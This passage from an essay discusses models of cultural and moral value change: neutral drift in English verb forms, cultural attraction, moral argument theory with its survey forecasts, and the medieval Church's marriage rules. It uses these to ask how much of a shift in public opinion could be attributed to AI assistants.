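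The denominator adjusts for drift moving a share further when the gap is long or the share is near 50%. Under drift, the values of *Y* scatter around zero. A standard t-test then checks whether their average is further from zero than the scatter would explain. The researcher doesn't need to know *N* beforehand, because a small *N* produces a wide scatter.

The polling institute in the running example couldn't use this test, because two surveys give only one change and therefore no scatter. If it had asked every two years and found 50, 52, 54, 56, 58 and 60% agreement, the test would decisively reject drift. If it had found 50, 57, 49, 60, 53 and 60%, the test would find no evidence against drift, because the same overall rise is much less steady compared with its ups and downs.

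Newberry and colleagues rejected drift for six of the 36 verbs. "Lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove" were gaining on the regular forms, while "weaved" and "smelled" were gaining on the irregular ones. They estimated that 30% of such rejections, or about two of the six, would be false alarms. Some of the causes they suggest are indirect. For example, "dove" gained on "dived" while cars were making "drove" much more common, and people seem to have extended the pattern of "drive" and "drove" to "dive".

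Drift was enough to explain most of the other verbs, including the change from "burnt" to "burned", which earlier work had described as a move towards regular forms. But failing to reject drift doesn't rule out that some force was at work. Newberry and colleagues think rhyme probably also favoured "knit" over "knitted", but too weakly to be distinguished from noise.

They also studied how "Say they?" became "Do they say?". They could not reject drift for questions, but they could for negative statements and commands. They suggest that "do" first became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then extended it to other sentences for consistency or ease. If so, an accident in one part of the language created a systematic pressure in another, and the later change can't be neatly divided into a random part and a directed part.

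### How the grouping of years changes the answer

Many verbs are too rare to give a reliable share for every year, so researchers pool data from several years. Newberry and colleagues show that pooling can turn a purely random series into a smooth S-shaped curve, which linguists often take as a sign of a directional force.

Karjus and colleagues reran the analysis with 13 ways of grouping the years. With most of them, the test rejected drift for about three to seven verbs, so the overall finding held up, but which verbs these were depended on the grouping. The test rejected drift for "snuck" in almost every version with a similar number of words in each group, and in none with the same number of years in each. For "burn", the regular form's share in the earliest group was 86% under one scheme and 36% under another. Under the first, most of the change seems to have happened before the record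 begins, while the second shows a rapid rise within the record.

They also constructed a series in which one strong force pushes a variant up and a second then pushes it down, and the test indicates drift. Similarly, if a church campaigned successfully for one answer and a political party then campaigned successfully for the other in the same decade, the changes in opinion could pass as random copying.

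Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023) offer a better method in *Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change*. The older test relies on a bell-curve approximation, which in principle allows a form's share to fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Their "Beta-with-Spikes" approximation gives separate probabilities to a form dying out and to it taking over completely. They find the values of *N* and of a selection strength *s* that make the observed history most likely, then repeat the fit with *s* fixed at zero. Finally, they simulate 1,000 histories with no selection and count how often the gap between the two fits is at least as large as in the real history.

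They applied both methods to the 36 verbs, grouping the data into periods of 10, 20 and 40 years. A standard check flagged 30 of the 108 results from the older test as unreliable, a problem that the new method avoids. The new method found the clearest evidence of selection in ten verbs, including "burn" and "spill", which Newberry and colleagues had given as examples of changes that drift could explain. Some results still depended on the length of the periods, and Guerrero Montero and colleagues think this reflects the history of those verbs rather than a fault in the method.

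They also tested the method on Spanish words that spelling reforms changed in the 18th and 19th centuries. Without the dates as input, the method located the reforms with good accuracy. A polling institute that has asked the same question often over many years might therefore be able to detect whether something began pushing the answers when AI assistants arrived.

An estimate of *s* from the time series still couldn't identify the cause, because *s* combines every systematic influence into one number. A small value would be enough to explain the running example, where agreement rises from 50% to 60% in ten yearly rounds. In this model, selection multiplies the odds of a variant by the same factor in every round. The odds must rise from 1 to 1.5, which takes an *s* of about 0.04 and moves agreement from 50% to 51% in the first year. An assistant, a television series or a change in the school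 curriculum could each have an effect of that size.

An opinion may spread without being favoured itself. *Cultural linkage*, a study of traits that people pass on together, shows that a neutral trait can look selected if it is paired with a useful one. For example, a view about farm animals might spread because it comes with membership of a party that people join for its tax policy.

### Ten rounds of copying

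To apply neutral drift to the survey item, suppose that people copy one another's answers once a year for ten years, starting from 50% agreement. The table shows how far chance alone would typically move that percentage. In the last column, people copy once a month instead.

| People who effectively copy one another | Spread after ten yearly rounds | Chance of a rise of ten points or more | Spread after 120 monthly rounds |
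|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.5 points | about 1 in 4 | 42 points |
| 1,000 | 5.0 points | about 1 in 45 | 17 points |
| 10,000 | 1.6 points | less than 1 in a billion | 5.5 points |

If 100 people copy each other at random, a ten-point rise is unremarkable. Among 10,000 people, chance alone would almost never produce one in ten yearly rounds of copying, though it might in 120 monthly rounds.

Guerrero Montero and colleagues explain that *N*, in the first column, measures how large the random fluctuations are. It isn't a head count, so the country's adult population doesn't belong there. *N* tends to rise with the size of the community, but only weakly when some people are much better connected than others. It also depends on how often people meet a variant and how long they remember it. For the verbs, Newberry and colleagues estimated values from about 80 to about 22,500, all within the same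 collection of American texts. If each round is one year, the ten-year spread on the survey item would be about 17 points at the lowest value and 1 point at the highest. Nobody knows where an opinion on euthanasia would fall in that range.

The length of a round matters less than the table suggests. Guerrero Montero and colleagues show that it only sets the units of *N*, provided that *N* was estimated from data in those units. For opinions, the data would have to be earlier surveys. If the institute had asked the question every year and the answer had barely moved, it could rule out 100 copiers, because 100 copiers would typically produce swings of 5 points a year. Larger values are harder to tell apart. With 10,000 copiers, drift moves the answer by about half a point a year, while two surveys of 1,000 people differ by about two points through sampling alone. Earlier swings may also have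 had causes, such as a court case or a film. Estimating *N* from them assumes that they were luck, but the institute is trying to find out whether such swings are luck.

Random copying may be the wrong assumption for attitudes. *COVID-19 vaccination attitudes and uptake*, a 2024 study of the influence of parents and peers, starts from the view that people seldom copy at random and prefer to learn from those who seem successful or who resemble them.

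### Nobody favoured, everybody influenced

Even if an opinion followed neutral drift perfectly, it would not be free of influence. "Neutral" means only that no answer has an advantage over another. In a two-answer version of the model, every person takes their answer from someone else in every round, so on the wide definition of influence, the whole population is always under influence.

We also learn little from this baseline about who has the influence. *The interplay between age structure and cultural transmission* treats copying as random even when people can choose only from a restricted pool of role models, such as those of a certain age. Suppose that in a country of 50 million, each person takes their view from one of 100 broadcasters, picked at random, and the broadcasters copy one another at random once a year. This is neutral drift, because no view is favoured. Public opinion follows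 the broadcasters, and its spread after ten years is about 15 percentage points. If the 50 million copied one another instead, the spread would be a fiftieth of a point. So the fewer people a society copies from, the more change counts as natural under this baseline. Someone who worries that a few AI systems might come to supply most people's opinions would want a baseline under which less change counted as natural when people copied from fewer sources.

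Neutral drift also doesn't predict which way values will move. Its best forecast for any future year is today's share, which for the survey item is 50%, with a band around it whose width depends on *N*. The institute can check whether 60% lies inside the band, but it cannot conclude that seven of the ten points were natural and three were not. It also cannot extend the previous decade's trend to reach 55%, as suggested earlier, because neutral drift has no trend to extend. Predicting a direction requires something that favours one answer, such as a habit of altering ideas in the same way each time people pass them on.

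The forecast also restarts from the level of agreement that the last influence produced. If an assistant pushes agreement from 50% to 60% and its developer then switches it off, the neutral forecast from that day on is 60%.

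## Disgust, harm and fairness: whether human psychology sets a direction for values

Under neutral drift, the polling institute has no reason to expect a rise rather than a fall. If human minds favour certain ideas, the natural course would have a direction, but someone would have to show that this direction comes from psychology and not from schools, laws or campaigns.

### Ideas that change the same way each time

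The anthropologist Dan Sperber introduced the concept of cultural attraction, which starts from the fact that people rarely copy an idea exactly. They rebuild it from partial evidence, and because their minds are alike, they often rebuild it in similar ways. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a student copying notes from a board on which the lecturer has misspelled a word. A photocopier would reproduce the error, but the student corrects it without thinking. If other students do the same, the usual spelling survives even though nobody copied what was on the board.

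Their account of colour words works the same way. A child learns "red" from whatever samples adults happen to call red. Human colour vision makes one region of the spectrum stand out, and the child's idea of red shifts towards it rather than settling on the first sample or the average of all the samples. Nothing similar steadies "crimson", so its meaning varies more from speaker to speaker.

Attraction differs from selection, in which people copy one variant more often than its rivals. Claidière and colleagues use the example of "data", a Latin word that English speakers first pronounced "dar-ta" and then, increasingly, "day-ta". In their invented figures, each use of either pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one. Each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", because hearers fit the word to English sound patterns, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta".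 If "day-ta" starts at one use in a thousand, the shares settle after 40 rounds at 86% for "day-ta" and 14% for "dar-ta". Selection alone would have left the shares unchanged, because both pronunciations reproduce themselves at the same rate.

Claidière and colleagues divide the causes of attraction into psychological factors, which are properties of people, and ecological factors, which are properties of their surroundings. For example, hallucinogenic plants and the custom of taking them are ecological factors that help sustain shamanism. People who believe in natural values need a different distinction, between what people would think anyway and what others have taught them. Claidière and colleagues count a speaker's command of the sounds of their native language as psychological, although everyone learns it from others. By the same reasoning, a moral reaction a child learned at school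 would also be psychological.

*If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, a paper on disagreements in this field, notes that researchers often overlook ecological factors and call attractors "cognitive". It also notes that attraction, as Claidière and colleagues now define it, covers every kind of cultural change. Finding that a culture is moving towards an attractor therefore doesn't show that human nature is the cause. Claidière and colleagues themselves describe an attractor as a pattern whose causes still have to be found.

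### A resting point that institutions can move

A small example shows how much depends on those causes. Suppose a community has two versions of a rule, A and B. In each round, 10% of the people who hold A end up with B, and 2% of those who hold B end up with A. If a share *a* of the community holds A, the share in the next round is

0.9*a* + 0.02(1 − *a*).

The share stops changing when as many people leave A as join it, which happens when *a* is 0.02 / 0.12, or about 17%. The starting point doesn't matter in the long run, because each round closes 12% of the remaining gap. After ten rounds, 40% of people hold A in a community where everyone held it at first, and 12% do in a community where nobody did. After 40 rounds, both communities are at about 17%.

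If a school starts to teach A, or a law starts to penalise B, and the second rate rises from 2% to 10%, the share of A will settle at 50% instead. People's minds work as they did before, and holders of A still switch to B 10% of the time.

The 17% share is no more natural than the 50% share, because the 2% rate also described people who lived under some set of schools and laws. Nobody has measured how often people change their minds outside any social setting, so a resting point always depends on both minds and institutions.

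This kind of baseline avoids one weakness of neutral drift, which restarts from wherever the last influence left people's opinions. If an AI assistant pushes the share of people who hold a view away from its resting point and its developer then switches it off, the share will return, but only if the assistant didn't change the rates at which people switch views. If the assistant had also changed what schools teach, the share would settle at a new resting point.

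The institute can't find the resting point from its two surveys, because the answer depends on how much of the gap between current agreement and the resting point closes each year. If 12% closes each year, a rise from 50% to 60% in ten years implies a resting point of about 64%. If 25% closes each year, the resting point is about 61%, and agreement has almost stopped rising. If only 2.2% closes each year, the resting point is about 100%.

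### Erasmus's rules for boys

In *On the Genealogy of Norms*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols (2002) used a real record of norms to look for a direction set by human psychology. He asked why some norms last, leaving aside where they come from. Because people remember information better when it arouses strong emotion, he expected them to be more likely to remember, enforce and teach rules against disgusting acts, and he expected those rules to outlast others.

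His evidence was *On Good Manners for Boys*, a 16th-century guide by Erasmus that went through 130 editions. As Morin (2011) describes the method in *When does psychology drive culture?*, one group of coders read several representative sections and used a checklist to mark the rules against anything likely to cause "core disgust", the part of disgust that many psychologists think varies little between cultures. Another group marked the rules that were still part of the manners they knew. Most of the rules against disgusting acts had survived, and most of the others had not.

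The sociologist Norbert Elias attributed the spread of cleaner manners in Europe to people becoming easier to disgust. Nichols thinks people's sensitivity stayed the same while the manners changed to fit it. If Nichols is right, a fixed feature of human psychology gave manners a direction over four centuries, and no authority had to plan it.

The study covers one book about manners, and Nichols's coders lived at the end of the period he was studying. Someone whose parents taught them never to spit at table may find spitting more disgusting for that reason, so the rule's survival could explain the disgust as well as the reverse. A checklist reduces this risk but can't remove it. Teachers and doctors also came to recommend cleanliness for health, which would have helped many of the same rules survive.

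Disgust can also support rules that modern readers don't approve of. Morin discusses playground games such as "cooties", in which children pretend that a touch passes on a disease. Similar games exist in countries as far apart as Madagascar, India and Japan. Sometimes the children decide that one child carries all the contamination, and they shun that child. One of the explanations Morin reports is that the games appeal to a mixture of disgust and moral feeling.

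### Why time and broadcasting matter

Morin suspects that Nichols would have got a different result if he had repeated the study a few years after the book appeared, because Erasmus's authority would then have carried more weight. More generally, he argues that people's personal tastes push an idea in many directions, so their effects tend to cancel out as it passes through more people, while the effect of any weak bias that everyone shares adds up.

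Suppose each person adds a shared push of 1 and a personal push of 10 in a random direction. Among 100 people, the shared pushes add up to 100 and the personal ones typically add up to about 100, so either could determine the overall direction. Among 10,000 people, the shared pushes add up to 10,000 and the personal ones typically to about 1,000, so the shared pushes almost always determine it.

One influential person can upset this within a small group. In the English parish of Warbleton, 43% of the children born between 1570 and 1630 received names such as Kill-Sin and Fight-The-Good-Fight-Of-Faith. The local minister, Thomas Hely, had given such names to his own children. Among the Puritans of East Anglia, fewer than 4% of children had them. Morin argues that long, awkward names that invite ridicule have a disadvantage everywhere, and that this disadvantage prevailed once Hely's influence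 was only one among many.

Broadcasting can have the same effect on a much larger scale. The Kwaio of Malaita, in the Solomon Islands, had kept their belief in ancestral spirits for perhaps two thousand years. They lived in tiny scattered settlements and had only conversation and ritual to preserve it. Most islanders are now Christians. Morin doubts that the doctrine of the Trinity is easier to grasp than the spirits, but missionaries have institutions that teach it, store it and remind people of it.

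The survey item meets neither of Morin's conditions for psychology to prevail, because ten years is short and a single broadcaster or AI company can reach most of the population directly. Even a universal bias could have little effect on opinion over a decade.

### Arguments that nearly everyone accepts

Some researchers claim that human psychology gives values a direction that is visible within decades, and they find it in how people argue. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, argues that people pass on culture mainly through abilities such as argument and selective trust, and less through imitation. If so, values may depend more on which arguments persuade people than on which rules they remember.

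Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and their colleagues in Sweden developed *moral argument theory* from this starting point. Their paper *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025) begins with six kinds of moral argument taken from earlier psychology. "Individualizing" arguments, about harm, fairness and liberty, concern what happens to individuals. "Binding" arguments, about loyalty, authority and purity, concern the group and its order. In surveys, most people respond to individualizing arguments, but only some respond to binding ones. Strimling and colleagues simplify this into two types of person, *moral liberals*, who respond only to individualizing arguments, and *moral conservatives*, who respond equally to both kinds.

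They also assume that the arguments people can use depend on the position they defend. Supporters of gay marriage can appeal to fairness and liberty, while opponents mostly appeal to purity and authority. The position that individualizing arguments support better has the *argument advantage*.

To illustrate the model, take 2,000 liberals and 2,000 conservatives, and suppose that half of each group agree with a statement that has the argument advantage. In a year, each person has a 50% chance of hearing an argument for some other person's opinion. If the argument goes against their own view, they have a 20% chance of switching, except that liberals who already agree with the statement have only a 10% chance. Over the year, 50 liberals start agreeing and 25 stop, while 50 conservatives switch each way. Agreement therefore rises by 25 people, or 0.6 percentage points.

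The next year, conservatives hear slightly more arguments for the advantaged side because more liberals now support it, so they begin to move too. After ten years, about 56% of people agree, including 61% of liberals and 52% of conservatives.

In general, let *d* be the chance of hearing an argument in each step, *s* the usual chance of switching, *q* the share of liberals and *a* the size of the argument advantage, from 0 to 1. If *l* is the share of liberals who agree and *m* the share of the whole population, the equations reduce to

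change in *m* per step = *d* × *s* × *q* × *a* × *l* × (1 − *m*).

If any of these quantities is zero, the movement stops. Otherwise, agreement grows until everyone agrees, so the model has no resting point in the middle, unlike the example with A and B.

Strimling and colleagues stress that nothing else in society has to change for this to happen, and that the arguments stay the same. The theory is therefore a serious candidate for a natural direction in values. But like random copying, it doesn't describe values free of influence, because people in the model change their views only when others persuade them.

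### Measuring an argument advantage

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, explain how to measure the argument advantage. Participants answer a moral question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. They then read a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly", and tick those that could justify their own answer, then those that people on the other side would use. For each argument about harm, violence, fairness or liberty, the researchers subtract the proportion who ticked it for one side from the proportion who ticked it for the other. The argument advantage is the average of these differences and can range from −1 to 1.

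People who agreed with a position and people who disagreed with it gave essentially the same measure, though one might expect each group to claim the best arguments for its own side. Men and women also gave essentially the same measure, as did old and young people.

The group's first large test, published in 2019, covered 74 moral issues in American surveys from 1972 to 2016 and counted only arguments about harm and fairness, according to Nautilus. The larger a position's advantage in these arguments, the faster its support had grown, among both liberals and conservatives. This would explain why gay rights gained support faster than abortion rights, where both sides have arguments about harm. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023) later found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and the trend in support across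 35 policies, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

Past trends are a weak test if researchers already know which way opinion went, so Strimling and colleagues included dates and numbers in their forecasts.

### Forecasts with dates

The 2022 paper compares three ways of forecasting opinion in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The first repeats the latest figure, which is the best forecast under neutral drift. The second extends each opinion's past trend. The third, based on the theory, calculates how fast each opinion changes from its argument advantage, using one conversion rate for all opinions.

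Strimling and colleagues first tested the three methods by using data up to 2010 to forecast 2018 results for 63 opinions. The root-mean-square error was 6.7 percentage points for no change, 5.3 for past trends and 4.5 for argument advantage. Over the two years from 2016 to 2018, the errors for no change and argument advantage differed by less than half a point. This fits Morin's view that steady psychological pressure shows up over longer periods. But most of the argument ratings came from a study published in 2021, so nobody could have made the argument-advantage forecasts in 2010.

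To test the theory, the researchers published forecasts of 102 opinions up to 2030 and decided in advance how they would judge them against the next survey. The pandemic delayed that survey until 2021 and moved it from face-to-face interviews to the web. The response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The survey included 60 of the 102 opinions. The typical error was 5.4 points for forecasts based on argument advantage, 5.4 for those that extended past trends and 5.7 for those that assumed no change. The theory met the researchers' criterion of beating the no-change forecast, but only by a small margin, and it did no better than extending past trends.

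Argument advantage did better at predicting direction, getting it right for 68% of the opinions, compared with 60% for past trends and 50% for guessing. Opinion had moved most on questions connected with two recent events, the protests after the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol. The theory's forecast was further off than a forecast of no change on whether people who advocate a military takeover should have free speech.

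When Strimling and colleagues removed 14 questions connected with these events, the theory predicted the right direction for 76% of the rest and clearly did better than past trends. They acknowledge that they hadn't planned this step. The theory had been right on about six of the 14 removed questions. The researchers argue that single events shift opinion once, while arguments affect it constantly, so the theory should do better over longer periods. That is reasonable but hard to refute in any particular year, since a failed prediction can usually be blamed on some event. The forecasts for 2022 to 2030 offer a fairer test.

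The 2021 result is evidence against neutral drift as a baseline for moral opinions. If opinions drifted at random, past trends would not help forecast the next survey, and they did help a little. But this doesn't show what maintains the trends. Arguments could maintain them, but so could decades of campaigning by the same movements, rising incomes or the replacement of older generations by younger ones. Jansson and Strimling (2025) argue in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* that opinion has changed too fast for differences between generations to explain it.

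### Thirty-three issues in 94 societies

If human psychology sets the direction, that direction should be similar everywhere. In their 2025 study, Strimling and colleagues tested this with two international survey programmes that have asked the same moral questions since the 1980s. They had data from 94 societies on 33 questions that appeared in at least two rounds, though no society had answers to all 33.

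The measure of argument advantages came from 965 people recruited online, 628 from the United States and 337 from Greece, who rated on a five-point scale how well each kind of argument applied to each side. The American and Greek results were almost identical, with an agreement score of 0.96 out of 1.

The researchers preregistered one prediction, that argument advantage would correlate with the average change in opinion across societies. It covered 25 of the 33 issues. The correlation was 0.87 for ten issues in 50 societies and 0.54 for 15 issues in 14 societies, though the second estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.83). With all 33 issues and all the data, the correlation was 0.63, which means that argument advantage accounts for about 40% of the differences in the speed and direction of opinion change.

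Other results suggest a shared pattern to explain. The researchers split the societies into random halves 300 times, and the changes in the two halves always correlated, at between 0.57 and 0.95. For the 25 issues that people in some societies were asked about at least three times, the changes in the earlier and later periods correlated at 0.66.

The table gives some of the individual results. The last column shows the share that would agree after ten years at each average rate of change, starting from 50%.

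| Position | Argument advantage | From 50%, after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 65% |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | 44% |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 59% |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | 63% |
| Euthanasia can be justified | 0.19 | 56% |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | 44% |
| Parents can be justified in beating their children | −0.28 | 53% |
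| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | 41% |

Of the 33 issues, 19 moved towards the side with the argument advantage and 11 moved away from it. In the other three, either the advantage or the change rounded to zero at two decimal places. The theory works best where the advantage is large. Of the 16 issues with an advantage of at least 0.3 in either direction, 13 moved as predicted, compared with only six of the other 17. Both programmes included questions on homosexuality, abortion and sex outside marriage, so some issues are counted more than once and there are fewer than 33 independent tests.

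If the institute's statement is that euthanasia can be justified, the table appears to give the missing third number. Agreement would have risen from 50% to 56% at the worldwide rate, or to 57% at the rate in the 50 societies of the registered analysis. That would leave three or four of the ten points to attribute to the assistants. However, euthanasia has a small argument advantage, and the theory has a poor record on such issues. Strimling and colleagues also warn that estimates for any single society are very noisy, because most have only a few surveys.

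A worldwide average has a more basic limitation as a natural baseline, because the countries surveyed had campaigns, court cases, films and churches that could also influence people's values. Most of the surveys took place before anyone had an AI assistant, so the average may be a fair estimate of change without AI, but not of change from psychology alone.

### When opinion moves the other way

The theory's largest error was on immigration. Arguments about fairness favour giving legal immigrants equal rights, yet support for doing so fell. Strimling and colleagues reply that their theory leaves out changing circumstances. The number of migrants has grown, and people may worry about economic effects that the theory's list of moral arguments doesn't cover. They add that, with so many influences on moral opinion, it is surprising that the theory is right as often as it is.

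The reply is a fair defence of a scientific theory, since an average tendency can be real and have exceptions. It is less useful to someone who wants a baseline, because that person has to say whether a fall in support for immigrants' rights is a departure from the natural course or part of it. If changing circumstances are part of the natural course, the baseline can't come from arguments alone. Acceptance of parents who beat their children rose slightly across 35 countries, although arguments about harm are strongly against it. Changing circumstances don't explain this rise as easily, and Strimling and colleagues don't discuss it.

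### Societies that weigh arguments differently

People in Greece and the United States agree about which arguments fit which positions, and an earlier survey found similar agreement in Britain, Brazil and Israel. People in different societies may still give those arguments different weight. Strimling and colleagues used questionnaires from 48 societies to measure how much more people rely on harm and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity. People relied more on harm and fairness in every society, but how much more varied a great deal.

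They treat this as a difference in speed. In societies with a larger difference, opinion had moved further towards the advantaged side by the first survey and moved faster afterwards. The evidence for faster movement is modest (estimate 0.17, confidence interval 0.02 to 0.32).

If nobody is a moral liberal, *q* is zero and, under the formula, opinion doesn't move in either direction. If some people responded only to authority, loyalty and purity and everyone else responded to all arguments equally, opinion would move the other way by the same reasoning. The direction therefore depends on the mix of people in a society, and *q* has the same role here as the schools and laws did in the example with A and B.

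If history can change that mix, it also partly determines the direction. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that growing prosperity makes people care more about individual rights and self-expression. *Global directions of change in moral norms* notes that this fits research linking a secure childhood to more reliance on individualizing arguments. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a recent study of ordinary behaviour, assumes that norms change when a society's priorities among these concerns shift, and lists several competing theories of what causes the shift. Older institutions may also have taught some societies to give so much weight to fairness to strangers.

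### Who decides which arguments people hear

The process described by moral argument theory also "can't work unless people are actually discussing it", Strimling told Nautilus. The researchers therefore left societies with low press-freedom scores out of the registered analysis. When they reran it with every society that had data, they still found a correlation. This shows that including those societies doesn't remove the correlation, but not that the theory holds within them.

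Discussion doesn't arise by itself either. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) assumes that people hear moral arguments and cites studies of media content as support. The political scientist Matt Miles told Nautilus that the people who connect moral concerns to particular policies become the powerful people in society. On this view, movements and editors produce the direction that looks psychological.

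Strimling answers that the people who spread arguments have limited freedom. "You can stretch it a bit but not that much", he said, because each position has arguments that fit it. Opponents closely agree about which arguments belong to which side, which supports his view. A movement can make people hear an argument more often, but it will struggle to turn an argument about purity into one about fairness.

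This answer applies to the direction of change but not to its speed, which the institute needs to divide up its ten points. In the model, the chance of hearing an argument multiplies everything else. In the example with 4,000 people, agreement rose from 50% to 56% in ten years. If people heard arguments twice as often, it would reach about 63%.

An AI assistant could have this effect without favouring either side. Suppose it passes on other people's reasons in proportion to how many people hold each view, and users hear twice as many arguments as before. If natural change means change that follows human psychology, all 13 points are natural, because the same minds are responding to the same arguments. If it means change without AI, seven of the points are not natural, because the assistant caused them.

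## Medieval marriage rules and markets: unplanned shaping of moral psychology

Societies differ in how much weight they give to arguments about harm and fairness, and one explanation begins with medieval bishops who wanted to stop relatives from marrying. This case is a good test of the view that a change in values is natural if nobody planned it, because the bishops wrote the marriage rules on purpose but were hardly trying to make people trust strangers.

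### From cousin marriage to trust in strangers

Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, propose that the Church's marriage rules changed families, which in turn changed how people think. Before the Church intervened, most Europeans, much like other farming peoples, belonged to clans or similar kin groups, married cousins and owned property as a group. From about 500 CE, the Western Church, later the Roman Catholic Church, began to restrict whom they could marry. It started with marriages that maintained alliances between families, such as a widow's marriage to her husband's brother. It then kept widening its definition of incest, which early in the second millennium covered sixth cousins and in-laws. It also opposed arranged marriages, ended legal adoption and polygamy, and often required newlyweds to set up their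 own home. Some family lines died out because they had no legitimate heir.

By 1500, much of Europe lived in small households, each built around one married couple, and clans had lost their power. In a clan, people do well by obeying their elders, fitting in and favouring relatives. Without one, they have to find partners, employers and help among people they aren't related to. Schulz and colleagues argue that children adapt to whichever of these settings they grow up in, and that Europeans therefore became more individualistic, less obedient and more inclined to trust strangers and treat them fairly.

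### Counting centuries under the Church

To test this, the researchers counted the centuries before 1500 that the ancestors of each country's people had spent under the Western or the Eastern Church, adjusting for later migration. The Eastern Church, which became the Orthodox Church, serves as a comparison because it never adopted the broad ban on cousin marriage and enforced its other rules half-heartedly. They also divided Europe into cells of about 14 by 7 kilometres, recorded whether each cell had a bishopric within 100 kilometres in each half-century from 550 to 1500, and averaged the results for each of 440 regions.

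They measured kinship in two ways. Their Kinship Intensity Index averages five features of a society, including a preference for cousin marriage, polygamy and households of several generations. It draws on anthropologists' descriptions of 1,291 societies, dating on average from about 1900. The other measure is the rate of cousin marriage in the 20th century. For Italy, Spain and France, they calculated it from requests for the Pope's permission to marry a cousin.

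The 24 psychological outcomes came from surveys, laboratory experiments and everyday behaviour. One was the share of people who would lie in court to help a friend whose reckless driving had killed a pedestrian. Another was the number of New York parking tickets that each country's United Nations diplomats left unpaid while they had immunity.

### Countries, regions and migrants' children

The researchers combined 17 of the outcomes into one scale of individualism and fairness to strangers. Across countries, this scale correlated at 0.63 with time under the Western Church. Countries with 500 more years under the Church differed by about one standard deviation, in the predicted direction, on measures such as respect for tradition and trust in strangers. Cousin marriage was 91% less common for each additional 500 years, equivalent to a drop from 10% to about 1%. One outcome, how important people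 think it is to behave properly, was related to neither the Church nor kinship.

Comparisons between countries can mislead because countries also differ in wealth and government. Schulz and colleagues therefore compared more than 200,000 Europeans with others in the same country. An extra thousand years under the Western Church was associated with a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. If underlying opinion follows a bell curve, that would correspond to agreement with the survey item rising from 50% to about 54%. The effect looks much smaller than in the first comparison partly because it is measured against the spread between individuals, which is much wider than the spread between country averages used there.

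A third comparison covered people born in Europe to immigrant parents. They had grown up under the same laws, so any difference linked to their parents' origins had probably come through their families. In this group, a thousand years was associated with a difference of 16% to 29% of a standard deviation, enough to move the item from 50% to between 56% and 61%.

The differences also appear in how people handle money. In the Italian provinces where cousin marriage was most common, fewer than 30% of households used cheques, and households kept about 40% of their financial wealth in cash. Where it was almost absent, more than 60% used cheques, and households kept less than 15% in cash.

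One result fits the theory badly. Schulz and colleagues expected much weaker effects from the Eastern Church than from the Western, and found this when they compared countries. Among the children of migrants, however, exposure to the Eastern Church was associated with larger differences than exposure to the Western Church on three of the four measures. For conformity and obedience, the estimates were 0.053 of a standard deviation per century for the Eastern Church and 0.029 for the Western. The Eastern Church lacked the ban on cousin marriage, so it should not have had the larger effect if the ban was the main cause.

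### Neighbours as evidence

Studies that trace present-day differences to events centuries ago, known as persistence research, share a statistical problem. Neighbouring societies copy each other, share ancestors and live in similar climates, so ten similar neighbours don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton.

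Treating neighbouring countries as independent can make estimates look more certain than they are. Suppose the world's countries fall into groups of ten neighbours with the same Church history, and that the other influences on their psychology have a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours, a figure invented for this example. The true uncertainty is then √(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 2.5, times the uncertainty calculated as if countries were independent. Schulz and colleagues' estimate for the Western Church on the combined scale is 0.13 per century, 6.5 times its standard error. With the corrected standard error, that ratio would fall to 2.6, and the estimate would probably remain statistically significant. Their estimate for kinship intensity is 4.2 times its standard error. If neighbours were equally alike in kinship, the ratio would fall to 1.7, which could be chance.

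Many things change gradually across Europe, including rainfall, the age of towns and distance from Rome. Two quantities that change gradually over the same area are often strongly correlated, even if neither affects the other. This could also explain the correlation between the Church data and trust. One check is to generate random maps that vary as smoothly as the Church data and see how often they predict trust equally well.

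Schulz and colleagues reran the country analysis with a method that accounts for similarities between countries that are close together or share a history, and report that the results generally held. Within Europe, they compared people only with others in the same country and treated everyone in a region as one cluster. Clustering avoids treating the 200,000 answers as independent, but it still treats adjoining regions as separate. Those regions are bound to have similar scores for Church exposure, because each bishopric counts for every place within 100 kilometres. The estimate for individualism is only about twice its standard error, so a slightly larger standard error could make it statistically insignificant.

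### Rules on paper

Historians have doubted how far the Church could enforce its rules, and some arithmetic supports them. Sixth cousins share a pair of ancestors seven generations back, roughly two centuries, and each person has 64 ancestral couples in that generation. If relatives never married and each couple had two children who went on to have children, a person would have 5,460 cousins up to the sixth degree. In a village of 300, a strict ban on marrying any of them could have left hardly anyone to marry. An account on the blog New Savanna (2019) describes priests and elders checking family trees before weddings, but few of them could have known all 64 couples on each side.

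In practice, the ban probably applied only to relatives people knew about. That may have been enough for the theory to hold, since a clan also depends on remembered ties. The Church could also make exceptions, and cousins were still requesting the Pope's permission to marry in the 20th century.

The researchers' best answer to doubts about enforcement is a second measure of exposure. The rulers of the Carolingian Empire, which covered much of western Europe in 814, worked with the Church to enforce the marriage rules. When Schulz and colleagues replaced their count of bishoprics with whether a region had belonged to that empire, they reached similar results. Patchy enforcement would also tend to weaken a relationship between exposure and psychology rather than create one. However, if people mostly ignored the rules, something else the bishops brought, such as schools or the doctrine taught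 in them, must explain the pattern.

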